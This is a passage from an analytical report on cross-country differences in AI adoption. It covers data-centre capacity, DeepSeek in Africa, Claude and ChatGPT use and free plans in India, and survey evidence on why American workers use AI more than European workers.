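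The United States and China together have 86% of the world's data centre capacity, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. The World Bank puts Sub-Saharan Africa's share at 0.6%, which per person is about a thirtieth of the world average, and considers only 5% of the region's facilities ready for AI. Techeconomy (2026) cites an industry forecast that Africa's capacity will triple to about 1.2 gigawatts by 2030, though this would only keep pace with growth elsewhere.

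None of these works tests whether data-centre capacity raises AI use, and simple comparisons suggest that it matters little to individual users. The United States and China have most of the capacity, but their levels of use in early 2026 were quite ordinary, at 31.3% and 16.4%. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) reports that more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 came from middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam. ChatGPT is not available in China, so most of that traffic came from countries with little of the world's capacity.

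Microsoft cites Singapore, Ireland, the United Arab Emirates and Norway as evidence that countries can adopt AI quickly without data centres or leading AI developers. Singapore and Ireland are poor examples, since both are major data-centre hubs. South Africa has cloud regions run by Amazon, Microsoft and Google and the highest AI use in Sub-Saharan Africa, but it is also richer and better connected than most of its neighbours, so it is weak evidence that local data centres increase AI use.

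World Bank Group publications differ on how much data centres matter. *Data Center and AI Investment Landscape in EMDEs* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, 2026), written for the group's private-sector arm, argues that access to computing power, data centres, electricity and fast connections increasingly determines whether countries and firms can take part in the AI economy. But in *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), the World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, says that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit. Both can be right if the first is about firms that build or host AI and the second is about people and public services that use it. Microsoft's figures leave out people who use an assistant inside their bank's app, so a shortage of local computing power could hold back business AI without showing up in those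 figures.

AI assistants also depend on electricity, both in data centres and in users' homes. Akwagyiram (2026), in *Africa's data center growth needs power sector overhaul*, reports a data-centre executive's view that African countries must open their power markets to private investors to supply the electricity AI will need. New power stations for data centres would not necessarily bring electricity to more homes.

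### DeepSeek in Africa

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offers a free assistant and releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Microsoft estimates that use of DeepSeek is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, but does not specify whether it is comparing use per person or DeepSeek's share of AI users. Use in Africa could still be low. For example, if 5% of AI users elsewhere used DeepSeek, 10% to 20% of African AI users would, which in Kenya would be less than 2% of working-age people.

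Microsoft's explanation is that DeepSeek removed the cost of Western assistants, including the need for a credit card, and released its model under a permissive licence. But DeepSeek is just as free in North America, Europe, Israel and South Korea, where few people use it. ChatGPT and Gemini also have free versions that do not require a card. Price could still matter more in Africa, because people who reach the limits of a free version there are less able to pay for more. This would make DeepSeek attractive to fairly heavy users, but it wouldn't explain why somebody with an occasional question chose it over ChatGPT. (Companies that gave away paid subscriptions in India have since provided a more direct test of price.)

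Openness is an even weaker explanation. An open licence matters to programmers and firms that run the model themselves, but most people who use a chatbot never read its licence. Microsoft's method counts visits to DeepSeek's own service. If its African estimate is based on those visits, it leaves out people who use a DeepSeek model through a local company's app, where openness should have its largest effect.

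Restrictions on American services probably explain much of DeepSeek's share outside China, which Microsoft estimates at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. These restrictions explain less of its share in most of Africa, where people can generally use American assistants. Even Claude has enough users in Ghana and Rwanda for Anthropic to rank both countries.

The remaining explanation is promotion. Microsoft says that DeepSeek, Huawei and other Chinese companies marketed the assistant in Africa and built it into telecom services. An advantage of this explanation is that promotion differed between Africa and Europe. But Microsoft gives no figures to support it and sells a competing assistant. A fair test would compare the change in use after such deals in African countries with the change over the same period in similar countries that had none.

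DeepSeek may also have attracted people who already used another assistant. Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, AI use grew by about 12% in Kenya and Zambia and by 20% in South Africa, compared with 18% worldwide. These figures are little evidence that a free assistant brought in many new users. They don't rule it out, because DeepSeek's breakthrough came in January 2025, so the figures for the first half of that year already include part of its effect.

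### The World Bank's case for small AI

The World Bank argued in October 2026 that the technology itself is no longer the main obstacle to using AI. Cloud services have made powerful tools cheaper and more widely available, but many governments and firms lack the electricity, internet connections, organised data, skills and management to use them. For Sub-Saharan Africa, the bank stresses the need for reliable electricity, better connections, affordable devices and data in local languages. It also wants countries to share the high fixed costs of digital infrastructure. In South Asia, it blames unreliable electricity, slow broadband and gaps in adult literacy. The bank reports that 43% of American firms use some form of AI, compared with about 23% of formal firms in India, with a larger gap for advanced uses.

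The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) treats electricity, internet access and education as arguably more important than computing infrastructure and shared data. This is plausible because a new data centre doesn't help a person who has no electricity. But the regional summary lists what low-use regions lack without estimating how much each shortage reduces use, and the shortages usually occur together.

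The World Bank advises sub-Saharan African countries to build "small AI", meaning inexpensive tools for particular tasks, adapted to local languages and conditions. Whitehead (2026), in *World Bank Tells Sub-Saharan Africa to Build Small AI, Not Frontier Systems*, says the aim is affordable applications that run on low-bandwidth networks. Camara, in *IA en Afrique*, gives two of the bank's examples: a farming tool called Darli AI and health services by text message in Kenya.

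People can use an AI assistant by text message on a basic phone, without a data plan or knowing how to use a browser. In Kenya, where nearly two thirds of people are offline, this could matter more than a better assistant. The advantage doesn't depend on the size of the model, because a large model in a distant data centre can also answer by text. A small model saves bandwidth only if it runs on the phone itself, which requires a better phone. The stronger arguments for small models are that they cost less to run and that their makers can adapt them to local crops, clinics and languages.

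Specialised tools also have drawbacks. Somebody must pay to build, check and update each one, often for a small group of speakers, and a farming tool cannot help with a job application. The World Bank says that low-cost applications are already improving education, health, agriculture and logistics in Africa, but its summary does not compare them with general assistants. Such a comparison would need its own measure of use, because Microsoft's figures do not count a Kenyan who gets health advice by text message and uses no other AI.

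## India: many programmers, low prices and low use per person

Most Indians are online, and India has one of the world's largest software industries. In August 2025 it accounted for 7.2% of Claude conversations, second to the United States with 21.6%, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Is Now Claude's No. 2 Market and Its Most Technical*. But its use per person was low, and Appel and colleagues gave it an AUI of 0.27, compared with 4.6 for Singapore. Over half of Indian use was programming, against about a third worldwide.

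Newer figures are similar. Anthropic's brief on India, based on the November 2025 sample, puts the country's share at 5.8% and ranks it 101st of 116 countries in use per person. By February 2026, its AUI was 0.28 and its rank was 98th, according to Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage* (2026). Software tasks made up 45.2% of Indian use in November, the highest share of any country. This is lower than the earlier figure of "over half", but Anthropic may have counted differently.

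### How the total can be high and the average low

India has about 980 million people of working age, nearly 27% of the population that the index counts. In August 2025, it had a third as many Claude conversations as the United States but about four and a half times as many working-age people, so its use per person was about one thirteenth of the American level.

India's software industry employs nearly six million people, according to its trade association. That is enough people to generate a large part of one company's traffic, but only 0.6% of the working-age population. India's 5.8% share in November implies an AUI of about 0.22. Software tasks made up 45% of Claude use in India and 34% worldwide. If those shares are comparable, Indians still used Claude for programming at only about 29% of the average rate per person, and for everything else at about 18%.

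Anthropic finds that India's use per person is about what the worldwide relationship between income and use predicts. The software industry has not raised use above that level, either because the industry is too small relative to the population or because something else offsets its effect.

Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi account for 52% of Indian use but only about a fifth of the population. Anthropic infers that technology workers drive adoption. But these places are also richer and more urban than most of India, which could explain the pattern too, and location data alone can't show which explanation is right. Delhi has 10.5% of the use and about 1.5% of the people, so its AUI would be about 1.5, well above the average for the countries counted. Programmers may not be the main reason, because many of the capital's software firms are in suburbs across the state border, unless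 Anthropic's location data assigns suburban users to the city.

Anthropic also reports that AI speeds up Indian users' tasks by a factor of 15, compared with 12 worldwide. These figures rely on Claude's estimates of how long tasks take. The difference may arise because programming, which tends to show large time savings, makes up a larger share of use in India.

### The IMF's concentration index

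In the IMF working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) measured how concentrated the time saved by AI is in well-paid occupations. They used Anthropic's data, which matches each conversation to a task in O\*NET, an American catalogue of occupations and their tasks. They multiplied the number of conversations about each task by the hours Claude is estimated to save on it, about 3.2 for modifying software and 0.3 for answering a customer's question. They added up the hours for each of nine broad groups of occupations and ranked the groups by pay in each country.

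The standard form of such an index is:

Concentration index = 2 × (average wage rank of the hours saved) − 1

Wage rank runs from 0 for the lowest-paid worker to 1 for the highest-paid, and every worker in a group gets the group's middle rank. If the hours saved are spread evenly over all workers, the average rank is 0.5 and the index is 0. If all the hours go to the best-paid 10%, the average rank is 0.95 and the index is 0.9.

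Unlike the standard formula, Fan and Nguyen's formula multiplies each group's hours by the group's share of employment, which counts the group's size twice. It gives 0.49 for the United States, while the standard formula gives about 0.45 on the same figures. The two agree when one group has all the hours, so the error hardly affects the highest scores.

High-income countries average 0.4 to 0.5, while most countries in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa score between 0.9 and 1.0. India scores 0.84, Kenya 0.78 and Tanzania 0.98. Fan and Nguyen conclude that the gains are spread relatively broadly in the United States but go to a small group of professionals in developing countries.

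However, the American gains also go mostly to professionals, who are 23% of workers and receive 84% of the hours saved. Even if they received every hour, the American index would rise only to 0.53, far below India's. In India, nearly all the hours go to managers and professionals, who are fewer than 10% of workers. Most of the difference between the two indexes therefore comes from each country's share of professional jobs, rather than from a wider spread of AI among other American workers.

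The data can't show who the users are. If a shopkeeper asks Claude to build a website, the index counts the saved time under programmers, and it counts help with homework under teachers. Coursework makes up about a fifth of Indian Claude use. Like the AUI, the index covers only one company's product.

Some of the scores near 1.0 may result from missing data. To protect privacy, Anthropic withholds a task when too few people in a country use Claude for it, which is the main reason 29% of the conversations in the country data have no task. Small samples lose the most data, and the tasks they lose are the rare ones that would make use look more varied. In 20 of the 81 countries that Fan and Nguyen followed through three samples, every classified conversation fell into a single occupation group. India's sample of about 58,000 conversations makes its score more reliable than those of most poor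 countries.

### What a subscription costs

Subscription prices matter mainly to people who reach the limits of the free versions. Anthropic introduced rupee prices in mid-2026, with Claude Pro at ₹1,999 a month with annual billing, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Introduces Indian Prices For Claude AI Subscriptions* (2026). CFi.CN's *Claude印度推出卢比定价 Anthropic本地化扩大第二大市场* (2026) puts that at about $21 including tax, compared with $17 in the United States.

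A year of Claude Pro costs about 9% of GDP per person in India (roughly $2,800) and 0.2% in the United States (roughly $90,000). The same 9% share of American GDP per person would be about $675 a month. The typical Indian earns less than the average because a small group earns much of the income. India's official household survey for 2023–24 found average spending per person of about ₹7,000 a month in towns and ₹4,100 in the countryside. Claude Pro would cost more than a quarter of the urban amount and almost half of the rural amount.

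Payment methods can also be an obstacle. When Anthropic introduced the rupee prices, it did not accept UPI, the phone-based system that Indians use for most everyday electronic payments, so subscribers needed a credit card or an app-store account. OpenAI already accepted UPI.

### Cheap and free plans since 2025

In August 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in India, a ₹399-a-month plan with higher limits than the free version. From 4 November, OpenAI offered new subscribers a free year (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users*, 2025). Google and Perplexity, which makes an AI search assistant, reached many of their users through the phone companies Reliance Jio and Airtel.

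| Plan | Who could get it | Price | Start of offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Pro | Airtel's 360 million customers | Free for a year | July 2025 |
| Google AI Pro | Students | Free for a year | 2025 |
| ChatGPT Go | Anyone in India | ₹399 a month | August 2025 |
| Google AI Pro | Jio customers with qualifying phone plans | Free for 18 months | October 2025 |
| ChatGPT Go | Anyone in India who signed up | Free for a year, then ₹399 a month | November 2025 |

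Perplexity ended its Airtel offer in January 2026, and OpenAI also stopped giving new users a free year of Go, according to PoweredbyAI's *India’s AI boom pushes firms to trade near-term revenue for users*. People who had already signed up for Go kept the rest of their free year.

### What the offers changed

The market-research company Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT's daily users in India rose by 607% in a year, to 73 million, more than twice the American number, according to a Reuters story in Khaleej Times. Most of those twelve months came before the offer of a free year of Go began, though the story presents the rise as an early sign that free plans increased use.

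Use was also growing very fast before the offers. AI News reports that ChatGPT downloads in India reached 46.7 million in the second quarter of 2025, up 587% on a year earlier. OpenAI had not yet introduced even the paid version of Go. Growth in downloads of generative AI apps peaked at about 320% in September and fell to 260% in October, before Go became free. Airtel's offer and Go's low price may have contributed to that peak, but the free year could not have.

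Gemini's daily users rose by 15% after the Jio offer began, although they might have risen by as much without it.

The clearest change was in revenue. AIChief cites Sensor Tower data showing that ChatGPT's revenue from app purchases in India fell by 33% in November 2025 and by another 32% in December. The combined fall was about 54%. The timing strongly suggests that free subscriptions replaced paid ones. The switch would have increased those subscribers' use only if Go gave them more than their paid plans had.

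India accounts for about 20% of the world's downloads of generative AI apps but only 1% of spending in them. Spending per download is about one twenty-fifth of the level elsewhere. Low incomes are one reason, but free offers also reduce spending, so the figure doesn't show how much Indians are willing to pay.

Claude's figures are weak evidence that people switched between assistants. Anthropic took its November sample nine days after ChatGPT Go became free, and India's share of Claude use was lower than in August. But India's AUI had recovered by February, while many people still had free subscriptions to ChatGPT or Gemini. To test this properly, researchers would need to count people who use any assistant.

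To show that the offers changed AI use, researchers would need to know how use would have changed without them. OpenAI charged for Go in more than 100 other countries while it was free in India. Researchers could compare the change in use in India with the change in countries such as Indonesia and Vietnam, provided that use had been growing at similar rates beforehand. They could also compare phone customers within India, because from July to October 2025 Airtel's customers could get Perplexity Pro free through their phone company and Jio's could not. If total AI use rose faster among Airtel's customers, and nothing else changed differently for the two groups, the offer would be the likely cause.

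It is too early to know whether use lasts after the free period. The first free years of ChatGPT Go ended on 4 November 2026, and plans renew at ₹399 a month unless subscribers cancel, according to Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*, reports that some people who try to cancel get an offer of ₹99 a month for three months. Renewals will be a poor measure of lasting use, because some people will pay only because they forgot to cancel, and others will cancel but keep using the free version. OpenAI can also earn money from people who don't pay, since it plans to show advertisements to users of both the free version and Go, according to Gupta's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (2026).

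### Farming, informal trade and manual work

Price cuts do little to raise use among people who have no need for a subscription. More than four in ten Indian workers are in farming, compared with fewer than one in fifty in the United States, and many others are street traders, drivers and building labourers. Their work involves few documents and little code, and few have an employer who would buy them an assistant. Anthropic reports that transport, food preparation and construction make up a smaller share of Claude use than of American employment.

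Differences in jobs can explain only part of why Indians use Claude less than Americans. Managers and professionals make up about 35% of American workers and at most 10% of Indian workers. If only these people used Claude, and used it equally in both countries, American use per worker would be about three and a half times India's. Actual American use per working-age person is about thirteen times India's. Lower employment among Indian women explains a little more of the gap, but the rest must come from differences between people in similar jobs or from use outside work.

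The gap is much smaller for ChatGPT. Sensor Tower's figures imply that about 7% of working-age Indians used it daily, compared with at most 17% of Americans, although its data may miss more people who use ChatGPT on a computer in America than in India. India had 73 million daily users, about twelve times as many people as its software industry employs, so most of them must be students or work in other fields.

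## The United States and Europe: jobs, computers and management

India and the United States differ in income, schooling, internet access and almost everything else that could affect AI use, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of jobs. Western Europe and the United States are much more alike. Most people in both are online, and ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month in the United States and about €20 plus value-added tax in Europe. Americans still use AI at work more than Europeans do, and differences in jobs, firms and management are among the likelier reasons.

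### Seven countries, one questionnaire

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed workers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands. About 5,000 people in each country answered in May and June 2025, and about 3,000 in January and February 2026. The researchers explained what generative AI is, named a few products and asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

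In early 2026, 43% of American workers said they used AI, compared with an average of 32% in the six European countries. The European figures ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in the United Kingdom. The gap had grown since the previous spring, as use rose by 3.6 percentage points in the United States but by only 0.1 to 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy.

The gap in hours is wider than the gap in the share of workers who use AI. Americans spent 5.2% of all working hours using AI, roughly twice the share in the United Kingdom, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy. American workers are only about 1.2 times as likely as British workers to use AI, so the average American user must spend about 1.7 times as much of their working time on it as the average British user. These figures are rough, because people chose from bands such as one to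 four hours a day and the researchers assigned a single value to each band.

The respondents came from a commercial online panel. Bick and colleagues weighted their answers to match each country's workforce, but people who join such panels may use AI more than similar people who don't. For France, Sweden and the Netherlands, the results are within four percentage points of Eurostat's household survey, which many people answer offline. The two sources differ by 9.9 points for Germany and 12.5 for Italy, where Eurostat's figure is lower. If the panel overstates Italian use but not American use, the true gap between the two countries is larger than the gap in the panel data.

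The survey also bears on the puzzle of why Microsoft's estimates put France well ahead of the United States in the share of people who use AI, although Americans use Claude more. Like Microsoft, Bick and colleagues count people rather than conversations, but they find Americans ahead. Americans also lead outside work. In *Discussion of "Mind the Gap"*, a response to the paper at a Brookings Institution conference, Demirer (2026) reports that 61% of American workers use AI privately, compared with 43% to 55% in the European countries. About seven in ten working-age Americans have jobs, so if 61% of them use AI privately, they alone make up about 43% of the working-age population. That is well above Microsoft's early 2026 figure of 31.3% for everybody. The online panel may contain too many AI users, but it would have to be far more skewed in the United States than in France to reverse the order.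 Measurement error in Microsoft's estimates therefore probably explains more of the puzzle than the Microsoft and Anthropic data alone suggested.

### How to split a gap in two

Americans may use AI more than Europeans because a larger share of them have jobs that suit it, or because they use it more in the same jobs. Economists estimate how much each reason contributes to the gap with the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, named after Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, who each used it in 1973 to study wage gaps.

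| | Workers in desk jobs | AI use in desk jobs | AI use in other jobs | AI use overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 50% | 70% | 16% | 43.0% |
| Country B | 40% | 60% | 13% | 31.8% |

The gap is 11.2 points. Now suppose that B's workers kept their jobs but used AI as much as A's workers do in the same kind of job. Use in B would be 37.6% (40% of 70 plus 60% of 16). That is still 5.4 points below A, and only the mix of jobs can account for the difference. The other 5.8 points, from 37.6% down to 31.8%, come from behaviour within jobs. Written out, the two parts are:

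Job mix = (0.50 − 0.40) × 70 + (0.50 − 0.60) × 16 = 5.4

Behaviour = 0.40 × (70 − 60) + 0.60 × (16 − 13) = 5.8

The second line has to use B's job mix. With A's mix it would give 6.5, and the parts would add up to 11.9 instead of 11.2. The formula printed in *Mind the Gap* mistakenly weights the second term by the American mix, but this does not affect the paper's estimate of the composition effect, which comes from the first term.

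An equally valid method is to ask how much A's workers would use AI if they behaved like B's. Job mix would then account for 4.7 points and behaviour for 6.5. The results of the two methods differ more when the advantage of desk jobs differs more between the countries. Bick and colleagues use American behaviour as their standard. AI use rises more steeply with workplace size in the United States than in Germany, France or Italy, so using European behaviour as the standard would probably have given a smaller composition effect.

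With real data, the researchers ran a single regression for each country to estimate how much a worker's age, sex, education, occupation, industry and firm size each add to the chance of using AI. They then calculated, for example, how many Germans would use AI if they kept their own traits but each trait had the same effect as in the United States.

### What the mix of workers and firms accounts for

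These traits are linked to AI use in much the same way in every country. On average, AI use is 25 percentage points higher among workers with a university degree than among those without one, and 14 points higher among workers aged 45 or under than among older ones. It is only 4 points higher among men than among women. In every country, fewer than 27% of workers in personal services use AI, compared with more than half in computing and mathematics.

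Among employees, the average gap between the United States and the six European countries is 10.9 points. Differences in workforce composition account for 6.1 of those points, or 55%. About four of the 6.1 points come from industry, occupation and firm size, and the rest come from age, education and sex. A gap of nearly five points remains between American and European employees who are alike in all six respects.

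The average hides large differences between countries, so no single explanation fits all of Europe. In Sweden, the mix of workers and firms accounts for the entire gap with the United States, and similar Swedes and Americans use AI about equally. In the United Kingdom, the mix accounts for none of the gap. British use would be even lower with the American mix, so the gap arises entirely because British workers use AI less than Americans in similar jobs.

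The remaining gap between Americans and Europeans seems to arise mainly in larger organisations. In American workplaces with more than 250 people, 53% of workers use AI, compared with 26% in those with fewer than ten. In the smallest workplaces, Americans are not consistently ahead of Europeans. This pattern fits an explanation based on management, since very small workplaces have little of it.

### Management and encouragement

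Economists have measured management for two decades through the World Management Survey, whose interviewers score firms on how they set targets, track results and reward staff. Across eight European countries, Bick and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between these scores and the share of firms that use AI. The scores come from 2013 and 2014, before AI assistants existed, so AI cannot have raised them. But the scores cover only manufacturers, the sample of eight countries is very small, and countries with well-managed firms also tend to be rich.

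Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems. The United Kingdom's statistics office found in 2023 that 2% of firms in the worst-managed tenth used AI, compared with 20% in the best-managed tenth. The pattern was similar when it compared firms of the same size, age, industry and region.

In their 2026 survey, Bick and colleagues asked workers whether their employer ties rewards to performance, promotes people for performance rather than length of service, and acts when someone consistently performs badly. They combined the answers into an index. Workers who scored one standard deviation higher on this index, roughly the distance from the middle of the scale to the top sixth, were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI.

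Performance pay might push workers to look for tools that make them faster, but the researchers think this is not the main reason. They also asked whether the employer encourages AI use, provides AI tools and offers AI training. Among workers who received the same support, the management index no longer predicted use. Training added nothing either, but encouragement made a very large difference.

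| What the employer does | Workers who use AI |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 10% |
| Provides tools only | 21% |
| Encourages use only | 47% |

American employers do more of this. In the United States, 42% of employees receive both encouragement and tools, compared with 17% in France and 16% in Italy. The share who receive none of the three is 44% in the United States, 69% in France and 70% in Italy.

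Bick and colleagues then added encouragement to the decomposition. Encouragement and the mix of workers and firms together account for more than 95% of the gap in five of the six European countries and 67% in the United Kingdom. In their paper, encouragement alone accounts for 80% of the whole average gap. One slide in *Discussion of Mind the Gap* (Sadun, 2026), also a response from the Brookings conference, instead describes the 80% as a share of the part that the mix of workers and firms leaves unexplained, which would be only 36% of the total.

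The 55% for composition and the 80% for encouragement add up to 135%, so they must overlap. When the researchers included encouragement, it accounted for some of the gap that the first decomposition had attributed to occupations, industries and firm size, probably because large firms and firms full of office workers encourage AI more. If an American bank encourages its analysts to use AI and a French hotel doesn't encourage its cleaners to, the difference in use could come from the jobs or from the encouragement, and the decomposition doesn't show which.

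### Does encouragement raise use?

Bick and colleagues call their evidence correlational, but other accounts of their paper make a stronger claim. Brookings' *Mind the gap* (2026), a summary for general readers, attributes most of the gap to management practices and uses the word "driven". Silicon Continent's *What explains heterogeneity in AI adoption?* also treats management as the cause.

Firms may encourage AI use where AI is already useful. Suppose there are 2,000 workers, half in jobs where AI helps a lot and half in jobs where it hardly helps. Half of the first group and 5% of the second use it, whether or not their employer encourages them to. Firms encourage 800 workers in the first group and 100 in the second to use AI. Then 45% of encouraged workers use it, compared with 13% of the others. These figures are close to the 47% and 10% in the survey, even though encouragement has no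 effect in this example.

Bick and colleagues compare workers in the same broad occupation and industry, which removes part of this problem. But a category such as administration includes both people who draft reports all day and people who sort the post, and the regression doesn't account for that difference.

The answers about use and encouragement may also be linked because they come from the same person. Someone who uses AI every day is likely to remember a manager's email about it, while a colleague who never uses it may have deleted the email unread. Demographics, occupation, industry and firm size accounted for 16% to 19% of the variation in use between workers. Adding encouragement raised the figure to between 42% and 47%. Encouragement could have a strong effect on use, but a jump this large from one question would also be expected if use affects how people answer it.

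Workers can also start using a tool before managers encourage it. Demirer points out that in the early 1980s employees smuggled personal computers into their offices and expensed them as office supplies. AI assistants are even easier to bring in. In what he calls bottom-up adoption, a worker tries a tool, colleagues follow, and a manager eventually notices and either approves or restricts it. A survey taken after the manager approves would show encouragement and use together, even though use came first.

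The gap in private use is also hard to explain by employer encouragement. Americans lead by 6 to 18 points outside work, where employers do not direct what people do, and by about 7 to 17 points at work. Encouragement may raise private use indirectly, if people who learn to use an assistant at work carry on at home. But it is just as possible that people who already use AI at home bring it to work, or that something else makes Americans more inclined to use it in both places.

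Other evidence suggests that encouragement has some effect. In the United States, about 12% gave never having heard of generative AI as a reason for not using it, compared with roughly 15% to 23% in the European countries. Americans were also less likely to say that AI was not useful for their job. A manager who demonstrates an assistant could change both answers. A Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found much higher use where employers encouraged it, and non-users often cited employers' restrictions. Employers may encourage AI because it is useful in their work, but usefulness explains bans less well, since firms have little reason to forbid something nobody wants to use.

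Even if encouragement works, that doesn't explain why European firms offer less of it. Sadun contrasts two possible reasons. Firms may be responding sensibly to circumstances, such as labour law, regulation and staff skills, that make it costlier to reorganise work around AI. In that case, telling managers to encourage AI would achieve little. Or firms may be missing an opportunity because they don't know which tasks AI suits, have no successful example nearby, or face resistance from experts whose skills it would devalue. Subsidised licences, shared trials or retraining might then help.

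Sadun suggests looking at the age and ownership of firms. Younger firms use AI more, and earlier research found that family-owned firms are less likely to delegate decisions and reward merit. Family firms face the same labour law as their neighbours, so if low encouragement in Europe were concentrated in old and family-owned firms, missed opportunities would be the more likely explanation.

In 2012, Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen reported that American firms got more out of information technology than European ones, and that management practices accounted for most of the advantage. American-owned workplaces in Europe also had this advantage, even though they hire from the same workforce as their neighbours and obey the same laws. Bick and colleagues have no such comparison for AI, so their evidence is weaker.

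### Exposure and computers in 35 countries

AI use differs more between European countries than between the United States and Western Europe. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses data from the European Working Conditions Survey. Interviewers questioned about 36,600 randomly selected workers in person across 35 countries in 2024, mostly in the first half of the year, so the sample includes workers who would never join an online panel. The survey question covered AI that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations" and named ChatGPT among its examples.

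Overall, 12% of workers used such tools at work, ranging from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about 25% in Luxembourg. Use has grown a great deal since then, but Henseke expects the pattern of who uses AI to last longer than these levels of use.

Henseke measured each occupation's exposure to AI from the tasks people do. Language models rated tasks by how much time an AI model could save on them, and an occupation's score is the share of its jobs that fall in the most exposed fifth of all jobs. In the least exposed occupations, 1.5% of workers used AI, compared with nearly 25% in the most exposed. Use was 10.1 percentage points higher in an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than another. The difference fell to 6.6 points among people with similar education, seniority and computer use, and to 4.9 points when their workplaces and industries were also similar.

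Exposure makes far more difference to AI use in some countries than in others. In Romania and Portugal, even people in highly exposed occupations rarely used AI. Henseke calculated how steeply use rises with exposure in each country and looked for national traits that go with a steep slope.

Digital intensity, the share of workers who use a computer almost all or all of the time, had by far the strongest correlation with the slope, at 0.88. For the other traits, Henseke held digital intensity fixed, which in effect compares countries where the same share of workers use computers this much. The last column below is a rough calculation from the number of countries.

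| National trait, with digital intensity held fixed | Correlation with the slope | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who had training in the past year | 0.49 | 0.18 to 0.71 |
| Abstract tasks in the average job | 0.41 | 0.08 to 0.66 |
| Workers' influence on decisions | 0.19 | −0.16 to 0.50 |
| GDP per worker | 0.04 | −0.30 to 0.37 |
| Workers with higher education | −0.13 | −0.45 to 0.22 |
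| Self-employment | −0.18 | −0.49 to 0.17 |

These correlations are with the slope, not the level of use, but the two are closely related, with a correlation of 0.89. In practice this relationship is nearly automatic, although Henseke argues that it is not, because use could rise by the same number of points in every occupation and leave the slope unchanged. Use in the least exposed occupations is close to zero and can't fall much further, so a country can hardly have low overall use and a steep slope. If use doubled in every occupation, the slope would also double. The table can therefore reasonably be read as approximate evidence on why some countries use AI more, though a country such as Montenegro, with moderate use and a flat slope, doesn't fit.

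Henseke concludes that the differences within Europe reflect how much computer work countries have, rather than how rich they are. The figure of 0.04 for GDP supports a narrower conclusion, that income explains little more once the number of people who work at computers is taken into account. As with internet access, holding computer work fixed may remove part of income's effect.

Digital intensity overlaps with the mix of jobs, since some jobs, such as bricklaying, involve little computer work in any country. But the same job can also differ between countries. An accountant may work on a screen all day in one country and partly on paper in another, and only the first can easily paste a column of figures into ChatGPT. Henseke's slope compares more exposed with less exposed occupations inside each country, so it reflects differences within the same occupation better than a comparison of national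 averages does.

The result for training seems to contradict Bick and colleagues, who found that AI training made no difference. But Henseke's measure includes training of any kind, even a safety course, so it probably reflects how much employers invest in their staff. The evidence is also weaker than the evidence for computers, because Henseke tested six traits on 35 countries, and the ranges for training, abstract tasks and workers' influence overlap heavily.

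### Who uses AI within an occupation

Henseke also compared employees in the same occupation. Exposure led to more use among people with higher education, people whose work involves solving problems and making difficult decisions, and people with a say in how their organisation works, such as those whose managers consult them about objectives and involve them in improving how things are done. Each trait still mattered when he considered them together, but workplace size and the freedom to choose the order and pace of one's tasks did not.

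In Henseke's survey, men in the most exposed occupations were 7.5 percentage points more likely to use AI than women in the same occupations. Across all occupations, men led by 4.1 points, almost the same as the 4 points that Bick and colleagues found in 2025 and 2026. But only 12% of workers in Henseke's survey used AI, compared with about a third in theirs, so men's lead was proportionally much larger in his. The two surveys also covered different countries and used different methods, so they don't show whether the gap is closing.

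Having a say in decisions might lead people to try new tools, or ambitious people might both seek influence and try AI. Henseke's comparisons can't separate these explanations, and he describes his results as associations. The comparisons also don't show that workers' influence explains gaps between countries. A trait can matter a lot within each country and still explain none of the gap if its average is similar everywhere. At the national level, Henseke found only a weak correlation of 0.19.

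### Firms in Europe and the OECD

Surveys of firms and surveys of workers show broadly the same European countries ahead, but the share of firms that report using AI depends heavily on the question. In early 2025, 7% of American firms and 4% of firms in the European Union said they used AI to produce goods or services. Among European countries, only Sweden, with 9%, and Austria were ahead of the United States. When Eurostat asks about AI for any business purpose, about five times as many European firms report using it.

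Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms only about AI use in production. When it broadened the question to any business function, 17% of firms reported using AI. Bick and colleagues estimate that Eurostat's questionnaire would have given about 34%, because it lists eight technologies and goes to the person in charge of computing. This would put American firms level with Dutch ones and behind those of Denmark, Finland and Sweden. A survey of senior executives found 78% for the United States and 65% for Germany, where Eurostat has 26%. The executive survey's sample contains too many large firms, and executives answered questions about their own AI use first, which may have influenced their answers about the firm.

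The trend is clearer within a single survey. Eurostat found that 8% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2021 and again in 2023, 14% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. That year, the share was above 35% in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, and below 10% in Greece, Bulgaria, Poland and Romania. The standard deviation between countries rose from 4.9 percentage points in 2021 to 10.0 in 2025, and Bick and colleagues describe the leaders as pulling further ahead. But average use grew to two and a half times its 2021 level, so the differences between countries shrank slightly relative to the average.

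Figures from the OECD (2026) are almost the same, with 8.7% of firms using AI in 2023, 14.2% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025. ICSB's *SME AI adoption gap widens* (2026), from a small-business association, breaks them down by firm size. The ratios are calculated from that breakdown.

| Size of firm | 2023 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
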